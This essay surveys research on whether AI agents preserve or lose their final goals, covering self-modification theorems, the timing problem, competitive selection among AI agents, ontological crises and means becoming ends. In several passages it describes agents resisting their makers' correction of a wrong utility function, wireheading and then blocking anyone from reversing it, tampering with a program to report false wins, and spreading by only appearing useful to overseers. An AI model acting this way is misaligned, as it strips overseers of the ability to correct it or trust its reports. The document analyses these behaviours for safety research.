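Omohundro regards his exceptions as odd cases, and the 2013 post describes such situations as rare and artificial. That may be right for the utility function that rewards being set to zero, but it is harder to believe about bargaining and threats. An AI whose makers inspect its goals and will switch it off if they dislike them is in much the same position as the clip-maker that faces being scrapped.

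### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems about an idealized agent that takes turns with its environment. At each turn, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will have next turn. Keeping the old function is one option among many, so in this model the goal persists only if the agent chooses it again every turn.

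They assume the agent can modify itself in any way at any time, which overstates what a real agent could do. They reason that if an agent with this much freedom leaves its goals alone, less capable agents, which have fewer opportunities to change themselves, will too.

They then compare three kinds of agent, which differ in how they calculate the value of the future:

- A realistic agent scores the future by its present utility function, and expects its later self to act on whatever function it has by then.
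- An ignorant agent also uses its present function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now whatever it changes in itself.
- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the function it will have at that moment.

The paperclip agent illustrates the difference. Suppose its utility is the number of clips divided by 10,000, so 1,000 clips score 0.1. It is considering a new function that gives every possible outcome the top score of 1. With that function, it would have no reason to work and would make only 10 clips.

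| Agent | Score for keeping | Score for switching | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 0.1 | 0.001 | Keeps its function |
| Ignorant | 0.1 | 0.1 | Either |
| Hedonistic | 0.1 | 1 | Switches |

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility to 1 in every situation. A hedonistic agent types the command. In their model, the agent receives utility every turn, and each turn counts γ times as much as the one before, so a utility of 1 every turn adds up to 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, that total is 10, and no other utility function could give more. Once it has typed the command, the agent only has to prevent anyone from changing the function back.

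The ignorant agent is in danger for a different reason. It thinks that modifying itself won't change its future actions, so it is indifferent between a modification that wrecks its circuits and no modification.

For the realistic agent, they prove that every later version will also choose the best actions by the original utility function. The proof goes one turn at a time. Suppose the agent has chosen well so far, and could now turn itself into a version that would act badly after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so becoming that version would lower its expected utility by the original function. An agent that chooses well wouldn't do it, so the next version also chooses well, and the same reasoning applies to the one after that.

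In 2012 Bill Hibbard proved that an agent has at least one best policy under which it doesn't modify itself. But the agent might instead follow an equally good policy that does make modifications. Hibbard's result holds even for ignorant agents, which lose nothing by staying as they are. Everitt and colleagues' result is stronger because it covers every best policy, however the agent breaks ties.

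Under their result, an agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster while behaving in essentially the same way. They see this as an advantage over a utility function that penalizes all changes, since it would be hard to write one that allowed only good changes. Bostrom notes that a change could even help preserve a goal. If an agent replaces the concepts it uses to describe the world, it may have to rewrite its goal in the new concepts to keep the old meaning.

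Everitt and colleagues conclude that Omohundro's drive preserves an agent's goals only if the agent can anticipate the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. The agent in their model always knows what each modification will do, so they don't address Arbital's case of an agent that wants stable preferences but can't tell which changes would preserve them.

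The model also leaves out the situations in which sensible agents would change their goals. Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. This excludes cases where others respond to the agent's new goals, such as a thief who is deterred by them or a firm that pays the agent to want staples. They also assume that the agent's utility function can't refer to modifications, which excludes an agent that wants to become compassionate. The theorem that realistic agents keep their goals therefore doesn't conflict with these exceptions.

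The theorem also does not cover changes made by anyone else, because in this model only the agent can change its utility function. A realistic chess agent that leaves its function alone may still tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. Omohundro warns that a robot built to maximize its register of chess wins might do something similar, since adding to the register is easier than playing chess.

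Everitt and colleagues recommend the realistic design only with reservations. If its makers got the first utility function wrong and want to change it, the agent will resist. If they intended its utility function to change as it learned what people value, it will want to make itself stop learning. Designers also make the agent try unfamiliar actions so that it discovers its mistakes about the world, but it may remove this habit because experimenting lowers its expected utility.

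### The timing problem

All these arguments assume that an agent that gives up a goal makes a mistake by its own standards. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis is supposed to apply to agents with almost any ends, so its defenders can appeal only to means-rationality. Southan and his colleagues argue that an agent that drops a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

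In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press it. On the second day she doesn't paint, but she no longer wants the wall to be blue. It seems that she never fails to pursue a goal while she has it.

They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and deny only that means-rationality requires the agent to keep it.

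This sounds less strange alongside a common philosophical account of means and ends. On that account, rationality forbids the combination of having an end, believing that some means is necessary to it, and not intending that means, so you can comply without taking the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* calls this the wide-scope interpretation and gives three ways to satisfy it. A student who wants to be a doctor but refuses to study chemistry could agree to study it, give up medicine, or stop believing that doctors need chemistry. Critics object that these aren't equally rational, and giving up the belief does seem worse than the other two, but giving up medicine is still reasonable.

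The student who gives up medicine is coherent from then on, but when Marian decides not to press the button, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she presses it. Critics of the paper say she is irrational at that point, even though she won't mind on the second day, because keeping the goal was a necessary means to achieving it and she didn't take that means while she had the goal.

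Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure now that you will lack the means you need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. If Marian abandons her goal, any resulting failure to achieve it can only come afterwards, when it is no longer her goal.

The critics answer that irrationality doesn't depend on failure. Suppose a man wants to catch tomorrow's flight and throws his passport in the river. He is irrational when he throws it, even if the airline later cancels the flight. If this is right, it doesn't help Marian that there is no moment at which she both has the goal and has failed to achieve it. She would have to show that she had no reason to press the button when she could, and she seems to have had an obvious one on the first day.

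### Goals about the future

Another reply is that the paperclip agent wants there to be as many clips as possible, whether or not it later stops wanting them. If it switches to making staples, there will be fewer clips, which is bad by its present goal even if the agent is content making staples. On this reply, the timing problem arises only for an agent that cares about nothing beyond the present moment. An agent that cares only about today's clips, for example, has no reason to mind what it will want tomorrow.

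Southan says the argument doesn't depend on short-sightedness. An agent could evaluate the future by its present goal while recognizing that it won't have that goal then. It might conclude that the goal's failure won't matter in a future where nobody has it. For example, someone might plan to eat cake whenever a friend offers it, drop the plan, and then turn down cake on Tuesday. Her refusal goes against the original goal, but she no longer has that goal when she refuses.

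People want some things only on the condition that they keep wanting them, and other things regardless. You may want cake tomorrow only if you still feel like it then, so you would lose nothing if you stopped liking cake. But you probably want your children to have enough to eat even if you stop caring about them. If a pill would make you stop caring, you would refuse it, or at least arrange for somebody else to feed them first.

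Gandhi's goal is like the one about the children, which may be why his refusal seems obviously right. Southan and colleagues point out that he may have a moral reason to refuse, because he thinks murder is wrong. An agent whose own well-being depends on its goals may also have a prudential reason. But the convergence thesis is supposed to cover agents with no morality and no well-being, so its defenders can't use either reason. They can still say that a goal can be about the future without having moral content, such as a goal about the total number of paperclips.

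Making a goal conditional doesn't always make the agent indifferent to keeping it, either, because the result depends on what the agent counts. If the clip-maker counts clips made while it wants clips, it keeps the goal, since abandoning it early would give a low count. If it counts failures at goals it has, it abandons the goal, since keeping a goal with a 2% chance of failure gives an expected 0.02 failures and abandoning it gives none. An agent that minimized this number would get rid of all its goals as fast as it could. Southan and colleagues say only that abandoning a goal leaves nothing dissatisfied, not that any agent would behave this way.

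Some of the disagreement is about the word "goal". The critics mostly think of a goal as whatever makes an agent choose actions that would bring about some outcome. On that view, an agent that could drop a goal without hesitation hardly had it. For example, if you tell your boss that your goal is to finish a report, but you will gladly drop that goal at lunchtime, your boss may feel misled. Southan defines a final goal more broadly, as any end that an agent intends to bring about for its own sake. He says that nobody knows what a superintelligence will be like, so we shouldn't assume that it will care about its goals as people care about theirs.

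### What is required and what would happen

The critics seem to be right about agents like the clip-maker. But even if Southan and colleagues were right, the timing problem wouldn't change what such an agent does. A program that ranks its options by the total number of clips it expects ever to exist will reject the staple goal, because it expects 10 clips if it accepts and 1,000 if it refuses. It would do this even if philosophers concluded that accepting the goal would break no rule of rationality.

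Southan accepts this and says the argument isn't a prediction about what any agent will do. Bostrom does want to predict what agents will do, so he writes about intelligence instead of rationality. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains, except any that will fall on a Tuesday. Many people would call the man irrational, but he could still be extremely good at getting what he wants, and anyone trying to predict his behaviour would need to know about this exception.

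The timing problem matters more to someone who wants to predict an agent's behaviour without knowing how the agent works. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes this kind of prediction as the attraction of instrumental convergence. Even if we knew nothing about an agent's final goals, we could predict some of its instrumental goals from its minimal rationality alone, and preserving its final goals is a common candidate. But minimal rationality isn't enough if goal preservation also depends on how the agent values the future. Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent, for example, is also a capable maximizer, but it abandons its goal at the first opportunity.

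In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to study agents with randomly chosen desires. He finds that instrumental rationality biases their choices towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom supposed. This bias makes an unknown agent more likely to keep its goals, but doesn't guarantee that any particular agent will.

Most agents also have more than one final goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals taken as a whole. The same applies to goal preservation. Suppose the clip-maker also wants its makers to be able to correct it, and values this as much as 2,000 clips. If they ask it to switch to staples, refusing would save 990 clips but sacrifice something it values as much as 2,000, so it lets them make the change. It judges the change entirely by its present utility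 function, as Gandhi did with the pill.

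## The view that goals need upkeep

An agent can have strong reasons to keep its goals and still lose them if goals fade without maintenance. Many familiar examples suggest that they do. People often abandon their New Year's resolutions by February, cultures often drop values their founders held sacred, and fish living in dark caves can lose their sight over many generations. These examples have different causes, and some are more relevant to artificial agents than others.

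### Resolutions and willpower

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, starts from the fact that people have limited time to think and need to coordinate with each other. Suppose you decide on Monday to take the eight o'clock train on Thursday, and you tell a friend when to meet you. If you reopened the question every hour, you would waste a lot of time and your friend couldn't rely on you. Bratman calls an intention stable when it rationally resists reconsideration. He stresses the cases in which you leave a settled question alone out of habit, without thinking about whether to reconsider it.

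On this account, an intention persists until something prompts you to reconsider it, as a rail strike might if you planned to take the train.

Richard Holton builds on Bratman's account to explain how people resist temptation. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he describes a smoker who would rather give up soon than never, but who wants each cigarette she is offered. Because one more cigarette is compatible with giving up soon, she can follow her strongest desire every time and never give up. She therefore makes a resolution, which Holton defines as an intention meant to defeat the desires she expects to have later.

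Holton thinks a person keeps a resolution through willpower, a separate capacity that she exercises by refusing to reconsider. She can remind herself of the resolution, but if she seriously reopens the question, she risks giving in. As evidence that refusing takes effort, Holton cites experiments in which people who controlled their emotions or attention against their inclinations had raised blood pressure and pulse. He also notes that reformed alcoholics relapse more often when they are tired, anxious or depressed. In Walter Mischel's experiments, children could have one cookie at once or two if they waited for an adult to come back. Those who could see the cookies were far worse at waiting, and the children who waited most successfully sang, covered their eyes or fell asleep.

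If values in general are like the smoker's resolution, they last only as long as the effort does. Holton compares willpower to a muscle that tires with use, but when Martin Hagger and colleagues tested that idea in 23 laboratories in 2016, they found an effect close to zero. Refusing a cigarette still feels hard, but the claim that it uses up a limited resource is now doubtful.

The effort needed to maintain a goal may also be temporary. Holton describes someone who forces himself to get up at six every morning for a run. After a while he goes without thinking about it and no longer needs willpower.

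And a resolution isn't a final goal. A smoker who relapses usually still wants to be healthy, so she has failed to act on a value without losing it. The case comes closer to a change of values if temptation alters what she thinks best. Holton believes it often does, "by corrupting one's judgement" (quoted in Liberman, *Reconsidering Resolutions*). Holton later proposes that a resolution includes a second intention, not to let temptation reopen the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* develops the objection that the second intention is just as open to temptation as the first. Yudkowsky made much the same complaint about robots that need one inhibition to protect another.

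The usual reply is that people struggle because they have competing drives, which a designed agent might lack. But the smoker's trouble comes partly from how she weighs the future. Suppose she can have a reward worth 50 on day 10 or one worth 100 on day 13, and she divides each value by one plus the number of days she must wait. On day 0 the rewards score 4.5 and 7.1, so she plans to wait for the larger one. On day 10 they score 50 and 25, so she takes the smaller one. George Ainslie, whose work Holton draws on, calls this pattern hyperbolic discounting.

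An agent that instead multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every day of waiting never changes its mind in this way. It values the rewards at 17.4 and 25.4 on day 0, and at 50 and 72.9 on day 10. The larger reward is always ahead by the same ratio, so the agent needs no willpower to wait for it.

The hyperbolic chooser's values did not change between day 0 and day 10 either. She chose differently because the same formula gives a different result when the reward is close. Some of what looks like fading resolve in people may likewise come from fixed values that never favoured keeping the resolution at the moment of temptation.

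The reply assumes a good deal about the agent's design. All the agent's wants must feed into one ranking of outcomes, and that ranking must not change with the agent's condition or how near a reward is. Habits and leftover impulses must not produce actions that bypass the ranking. Yudkowsky had roughly this kind of agent in mind in 2001. An agent that gets its wants from training may be quite different, since nobody wrote those wants down or decided how they should combine. If training leaves it with several impulses, and different ones control its actions in different circumstances, it could have something like the smoker's problem.

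### Values handed down

Unlike a single person, a culture has to keep passing on its values, because its members die and children are born without them. Parents, schools, priests and courts teach the values to each generation and deal with people who ignore them. If the teaching stopped for a generation, much of the culture would disappear, even if nobody attacked it.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that cultures also depended on a harsher sort of upkeep. In *Our Big Oops*, he describes the world of three hundred years ago as hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, all reluctant to change and exposed to war, famine and disease. When one of them drifted into harmful habits, its neighbours soon replaced it. Those cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into something like a single culture shared by the world's elites. Cultures now hardly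 ever die, because of peace and wealth. Meanwhile the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change the old norms. Hanson concludes that norms may long have been drifting in ways that make societies less able to sustain themselves, and he considers falling fertility the most plausible example.

The competition Hanson describes removed cultures that did badly, but it never preserved any particular culture's values. A peasant who cared about his village's old ways would not have seen them preserved by a neighbouring village taking over the land. Hanson's argument is about whether cultures stay workable, and it supports the upkeep view only because it implies that values drift without outside pressure.

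He expects some norms to drift at random and others to revert towards a human nature that culture had pushed against. This second change would make people more like their foraging ancestors, with more leisure, travel and promiscuity and less religion, war and self-control. His evidence for it is weak, since greater wealth alone could explain much of this pattern.

A norm slides only if something pulls it away from what is taught. Let 0 stand for human nature and 1 for a culture's ideal. Suppose that in each generation nature pulls a norm 10% of the way back to 0, while teaching moves it 40% of the remaining distance towards 1. The norm settles at 0.8, where the two balance. If the teaching stops, the norm falls below 0.4 within seven generations. But if nature's pull is zero, even weak teaching eventually brings the norm close to 1, and it stays there after the teaching stops. An artificial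 agent would therefore need continual teaching against such a slide only if other tendencies kept pulling at its values. A program that reads its goal from a file has no such tendencies, but a model trained first to imitate human writing and only afterwards to hold particular values might.

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives another reason to think AI would escape cultural drift. He says a major cause of changing values is that people die and their successors often disagree with them. Artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI able to do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people, need not age or die. It could also use error correction to store complicated values more exactly than any book does. Biotechnology that stopped people ageing might have a similar effect, because leaders could stay in office indefinitely. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*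 likewise lists the first immortal beings among developments that could give present events extremely long-lasting effects.

Death accounts for some of the drift, but not all of it. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021. Roughly half of the adults in 2021 were already adults in 1996. If none of them had changed their minds, support could not have passed about 64%, even if everyone else had been in favour. Many people must therefore have changed their views.

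Hanson thinks the peasant cultures of three hundred years ago changed more slowly than cultures do now, even though people died younger and generations replaced each other at least as fast. Generational turnover gives values a chance to change, but how much they change seems to depend on other things, such as how many rival ideas people encounter. An immortal agent would not go through generational turnover, but its values could still change.

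Assadi adds that if AI systems did drift, people might reset them to an earlier state. That would be a great advantage over human institutions. But a civilization that relied on such resets would still be maintaining its values, though with fewer resources and greater accuracy than schools and courts allow.

### Traits that nothing tests

Hanson's account of modern culture resembles what biologists call relaxed selection, in which a trait that once helped animals survive stops mattering and decays over many generations. River fish with a damaged eye gene tend to leave fewer young. In a dark cave the damage doesn't put a fish at a disadvantage, and several cave populations have gone blind.

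Suppose each fish has one copy of the gene, mutation breaks 1 copy in 100,000 every generation, and a fish with a broken copy leaves 1% fewer young. Selection removes broken copies as fast as mutation creates them when about 0.1% of copies are broken. If blindness no longer reduces the number of young, broken copies accumulate, and after 100,000 generations about 63% of copies are broken. Mutation is no faster in the cave than it was in the river, but in the river selection removed the damage to eyes.

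An agent's values could decay like this if something keeps making small changes to the agent and nothing tests the values. For example, developers might retrain an AI system every month and test it only on the work that customers pay for. If the system stopped being scrupulous about something customers never raise, these tests would not catch the change. In a 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop, San Diego*, Beren Millidge argued more broadly that human values came out of fierce competition, and that slack, meaning freedom from such pressure, tends in practice to produce drift. A commenter on the post *decoupling deliberation from competition* has the same worry about good habits of reasoning, which in his view spread largely because societies had to adopt them to keep up with others or avoid conquest.

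However, relaxed selection doesn't show that values fade by themselves. Without mutation, the cave fish would keep their useless eyes indefinitely. Some cave fish may also lose their eyes because eyes use energy, in which case selection removes them. Applying the analogy to an AI requires specifying what corresponds to mutation and whether keeping the value has any disadvantage.

### How a population changes when its members don't

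Selection can also change what most agents want without changing any individual agent. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts with three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects AI agents to meet all three because firms will adapt agents to different jobs, developers will build new agents from old ones or train them on similar data, and customers will adopt some agents more widely than others. The conditions don't require genes or exact copying.

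He imagines firms that give their agents a goal and limits on how to pursue it. Most firms tell their agents not to break the law, but a few less responsible firms tell theirs not to get *caught* breaking it. The laxer agents have every option the strict ones have and more, so on average they do better, and other firms copy them.

Suppose there are 90 strict agents and 10 lax ones. In each round, all the strict agents remain, while the number of lax agents grows by 20%. After one round there are 12 lax agents, and the strict share has fallen from 90% to 88.2%. After 13 rounds the lax agents are in the majority, and after 30 they make up 96% of the population. The original 90 strict agents are still there and as law-abiding as ever, and each could have refused Yudkowsky's pill in every round.

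Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which separates the two ways in which a population's average can change:

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is an agent's score on some trait, w is how many agents it contributes to the next round (counting itself if it stays), and a bar marks an average. The covariance is positive when agents with more of the trait contribute more. The last term covers any difference between an agent and its successors. Strict agents score 1 and lax agents score 0. Since no agent changes and every successor matches its original, the last term is zero. The covariance is −0.018 and average w is 1.02, so the strict share falls by about 0.0176, from 90% to 88.2%. An agent that guards its values perfectly makes its own contribution to the last term zero, but it has no control over the covariance.

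So a fact about an agent's surroundings could rule out this kind of change, but no argument about its motives can, however good. Hendrycks accepts that worldwide coordination could prevent the competition. Assadi adds that a world government could too, as could weapons that favoured defence so strongly that nobody had to keep up with their neighbours.

Hendrycks goes further and predicts which values will prevail. He expects selfish agents to spread, and he calls conduct "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own kind at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, counts it as selfish when an AI helps people build more capable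 AIs that happen to be harder to interpret, since people then have less control. Hendrycks also expects selfish agents to spread fast, because the amount of change depends on the number of generations, and several generations of AI might fit into a few minutes.

It is less certain that selection would favour selfish AIs than that selection would occur. Dogs are friendlier than the wolves they were bred from because breeders kept the friendly ones. As long as customers and regulators decide which AIs spread, they could favour honest and law-abiding ones. Hendrycks answers that an agent can also spread by only appearing useful, and that overseers will check less as years pass without mishap. If he is right, buyers would be choosing AIs on appearances. How much selfishness that would produce depends on how often the deception is discovered and how severe the consequences are for the agent. His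 paper gives stories and analogies on this point but no estimate.

This kind of competition has reshaped human life before. Assadi's example is farming, which fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did. Early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than foragers, but there were more of them, and over thousands of years they won most of the fights over territory. Probably few foragers would have chosen that outcome. He calls a future that arises this way "evolutionary", and imagines competition gradually making digital minds more devoted to their work or more afraid of doing it badly. Just as whales lost their feet, such minds might lose goals that no longer help them compete.

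### Whether values and competition come apart

An agent can compete well without valuing winning. Suppose two AIs each start with 100 units of wealth and earn 10% a year. One is a miser that only wants to be rich and reinvests everything, and the other is an altruist that wants to help people and gives away 5% of its wealth every year. After 50 years the miser has about 11,700 units and the altruist about 900, so the altruist's share of their joint wealth has dropped from half to 7%.

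But the altruist could anticipate this and reinvest everything too. It would then also have 11,700 units after 50 years, far more than the 980 or so it would otherwise have given away in total. If it values helping people later as much as helping them now, it should wait. Bostrom's convergent instrumental values suggest the same thing, since agents with very different final goals have similar reasons to acquire resources. Competition would then affect the agents' methods but not their final goals.

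This reply works well for goals about the distant future, but it doesn't help an agent that wants to relieve suffering this year, because waiting would defeat the purpose. It also doesn't help the strict agents, who object to breaking the law as such and so can't use the lax agents' methods. A population might therefore keep its patient altruists but lose every agent that has scruples about means.

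The altruist also needs the competition to end or at least ease, because if it starts giving while its rivals are still reinvesting, it falls behind from then on. An altruist that waits forever keeps its altruism but benefits nobody, and an outside observer could hardly tell it from a miser.

Even when every agent competes in the same way, the mix of goals in a population of fixed size can drift by chance, without selection, as the shares of gene variants do. If 60% of the agents start with one goal and 40% with another, one goal will eventually take over, and there is a 60% chance that it will be the majority's. Again, this happens without any individual agent changing its mind.

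Keeping a goal may put an agent at a disadvantage. An agent that cares what its copies and later versions will want has to check them, while a rival that is content with any powerful successor can skip the checks. If checking uses 2% of an agent's resources in each round, an agent that starts with the same resources as such a rival has only about 12% of their combined resources after 100 rounds. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, thinks that agents who care about outcomes have a strong incentive to prevent goal drift, but that preventing it looks very difficult in complex systems.

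There is also some pressure towards checking that values are preserved, because a careless agent's descendants will want all sorts of things, so its own values don't spread very far even if its descendants do. Competition might therefore favour a moderate amount of checking. That amount would be lower when there are new territories or technologies to seize, since an agent that stops to check loses more by the delay, and higher when growth has slowed and everything has an owner. Checking could also become so quick and easy that it hardly slows an agent down, and then a careful agent would keep both its values and its competitive position.

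Katja Grace's doubt about AIs that play along in training also applies to the patient altruist. While it competes exactly as a miser would, nothing selects for its wish to help people. Its altruism will be lost, as cave fish lost their eyes, unless the agent stores and copies it with almost no errors or deliberately tests it.

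## Change from within through learning and reflection

An altruist that waits centuries before helping anyone will learn a great deal, even if it stores and copies its values without error. It will replace its theories, pick up habits and encounter arguments about what counts as helping people. Premise 3 of the inertia claim is that ordinary thinking of this kind does not change final goals.

### Where an agent keeps its goals

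A chess program that improves by playing against itself revises its estimates of how good each position is, but the rule that checkmate wins sits in a separate part of the program that learning never changes. However strong the program becomes, it keeps playing for checkmate. If engineers could build a general agent like this, with its final goal in a file that the learning process can read but not write to, premise 3 would be easy to accept.

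People's values seem to be made up of parts that learning can change. A woman's honesty includes a concept of lying, a habit of noticing when she is about to mislead someone, and a feeling of unease if she does. Suppose she takes a job in sales and learns that customers discount whatever a salesman tells them. Some exaggerations then stop striking her as lies. What she learned about customers may be true, and it changed her concept of lying without her ever deciding to care less about honesty.

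Neural networks are more like the saleswoman than the chess program. Training adjusts the same numbers whether a model is learning chemistry or politeness, and developers don't reserve any of them for its goals. Carlsmith's altruist had the same problem, because the machine couldn't improve his brick-stacking without also affecting his values.

Learning can change values spread through a network only while the network is still learning. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, in a discussion it calls speculative, says that agents' goals can drift if the agents keep adapting, but not if they are essentially fixed after training. It expects agents to keep adapting because people want them to get better at their work. Freezing the network gives only partial protection, since a frozen model can still read, keep notes and act on conclusions it wrote down earlier.

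An agent might knowingly accept a risk that learning will change its values. Suppose the paperclip agent expects to make 1,000 clips, and a course in metallurgy would raise this to 1,500. But there is a 5% chance that the course will make it want staples instead, in which case it will make only 10 clips. If it studies, it can expect to make 0.95 × 1,500 + 0.05 × 10 = 1,425.5 clips, so it studies, and it would do so at any risk below about 34%. If it takes ten courses with a 5% risk each, it has only about a 60% chance of still wanting clips at the end.

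Gandhi could refuse the pill because he knew what it did, but you can't know how a book will change you until you have read it. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), a reply to a paper on AI autonomy, the computer scientist Louise Dennis points out that an agent's model of the world is never perfect, because a perfect model would have to be as complex as the world. An agent that never takes an action it believes will change its utility function may therefore still take one that does.

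Keeping the goal in a separate file doesn't entirely solve the problem either. The file contains symbols, and the agent has to connect them to the world using concepts it learns. The chess program doesn't have this problem because the rules of chess define checkmate completely, but few goals about the outside world are so well defined.

### When the agent's picture of the world changes

An agent's ontology is its model of what its environment contains and how the environment behaves. If the agent's utility function assigns numbers to states in that model, the function may not apply to anything in a better model that the agent later adopts. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. In its example, an agent that knows classical physics wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms.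 The agent then adopts a model based on quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all.

The pill argument doesn't help this agent. Gandhi can use his current values to compare a future with the pill to one without it, but the agent can't score any future in its new model until it has translated its utility function. It therefore can't simply use that function to choose the translation.

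De Blanc works out a translation for a very small world. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 anywhere else. Then the agent discovers that the corridor has five squares.

The method looks for a function φ that matches each state s in the new model with a state t in the old one, or with several old states, each with a probability. The new utility of a state is the average utility of the old states it matches:

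U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

To find φ, he also looks for a function that goes the other way, from old states to new ones. He wants each model to be able to stand in for the other. If you translate a square of the long corridor into the short one, take a step there and translate back, you should get about the same prediction as if you had stepped in the long corridor directly. The two models should also predict the same sights. A program adjusts both functions to make the total mismatch as small as it can. The best result from ten runs was:

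| Square in the new corridor | Matching square in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The new right end matches the old right end, so the agent goes there, as most people would expect it to.

The answer is less obvious if the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, which was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the longer corridor, square 3 is two steps from the left end and square 4 is one step from the right end. Under this translation, square 4 scores 1 and square 3 scores about 0.5, so the agent goes to square 4. But it is hard to see why choosing square 3 would be a mistake, since the two were the same square in the old corridor and the old goal didn't distinguish between them.

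De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true at the ends of the five-square corridor, but the middle square maps back to itself only 28% of the time. The search also reached different solutions from different starting points. He describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

He considers avoiding the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, because the range of possible inputs stays the same when the agent's theories change. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximizing a reward signal. But an agent's makers usually care about the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. Before switching the agent on, programmers could instead translate the utility function into every model it might ever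 adopt, but in 1850 this would have required them to think of quantum mechanics.

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig doubts that any wording is safe, because even the metre depends on the definitions of light, vacuum and second, which rest on physical theories that could turn out to be wrong. *Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) asks how we would carry out instructions that mentioned phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things give off. We could not follow them as their writers intended. We could instead ask what the writers would have meant if they had known what we know, but people who try to interpret old constitutions this way disagree a great deal.

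Many goals would probably survive a change in the agent's model of the world with little damage. Quantum physics had to account for the same thermometer readings as the old physics, so nobody needed to reconsider how warm to keep a bedroom. The danger is greater when the new model has nothing that fills the old concept's role, or has two things that fill it equally well. A goal about people's welfare could become hard to apply if an agent that can copy minds stopped thinking of people as separate individuals.

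### When a means becomes an end

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses the term intrinsification for the process by which something people want as a means becomes something they want for its own sake. For example, nobody is born wanting money, but some people keep accumulating it with nothing in mind to buy. The paper cites evidence that receiving money can activate the brain's reward system in the same way as a pleasant taste. Its explanation is that buying what you want is rewarding and usually involves money, so the brain comes to associate money with reward until money is rewarding by itself. Reinforcement learning also strengthens whatever tends to precede reward, so an AI that often succeeds by gaining power might come to want power in general.

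Yudkowsky's answer is that an instrumental goal is a bug if it persists after it stops serving its purpose. This answer works for an agent that calculates the worth of each means from its ends, but an agent that learns by association may instead store the worth of the means as a separate number.

Suppose an agent stores a value for money that starts at 0 and moves 10% of the remaining distance towards 1 each time money leads to something good. After 30 purchases, the value is 0.96. If money then stops buying anything, the value moves 10% of the way back towards 0 each time the agent receives money that leads to nothing, and it falls below 0.5 after the seventh time. The agent keeps wanting money for a while after it has become useless, but the same learning that created the attachment also removes it.

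The attachment lasts only if something prevents the correction. Training might stop while the number is high. The agent might hoard its money and never discover that the money has become worthless. Or the agent might by then be able to protect its goals, and refuse to have its love of money removed, as Gandhi refused the pill.

To check whether a means has become an end for an agent, you could make the means stop serving its original end, make sure the agent knows this, and see whether it still pursues the means. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tried something similar and found that their agents drifted more the longer they had spent on an instrumental goal. Power would be difficult to test this way because it is useful for almost everything. For the same reason, an agent that had come to value power as an end would rarely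 meet a situation that corrected this.

### Filling in a vague goal

Some goals also need more thought before anyone can act on them. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks what counts as a paperclip for an AI that wants as many as possible. Do staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy they would snap in use? Does an object still count as a paperclip if the AI has used up all the paper, and all the people, to make more?

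Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so an AI with a complex goal has to learn what the goal is. Petersen calls the problem with this Hume's dilemma. If the AI revises its final goal for a reason, the standard that supplied the reason seems to have already been its real final goal. If it revises the goal for no reason, the revision is arbitrary and the AI hasn't learned anything.

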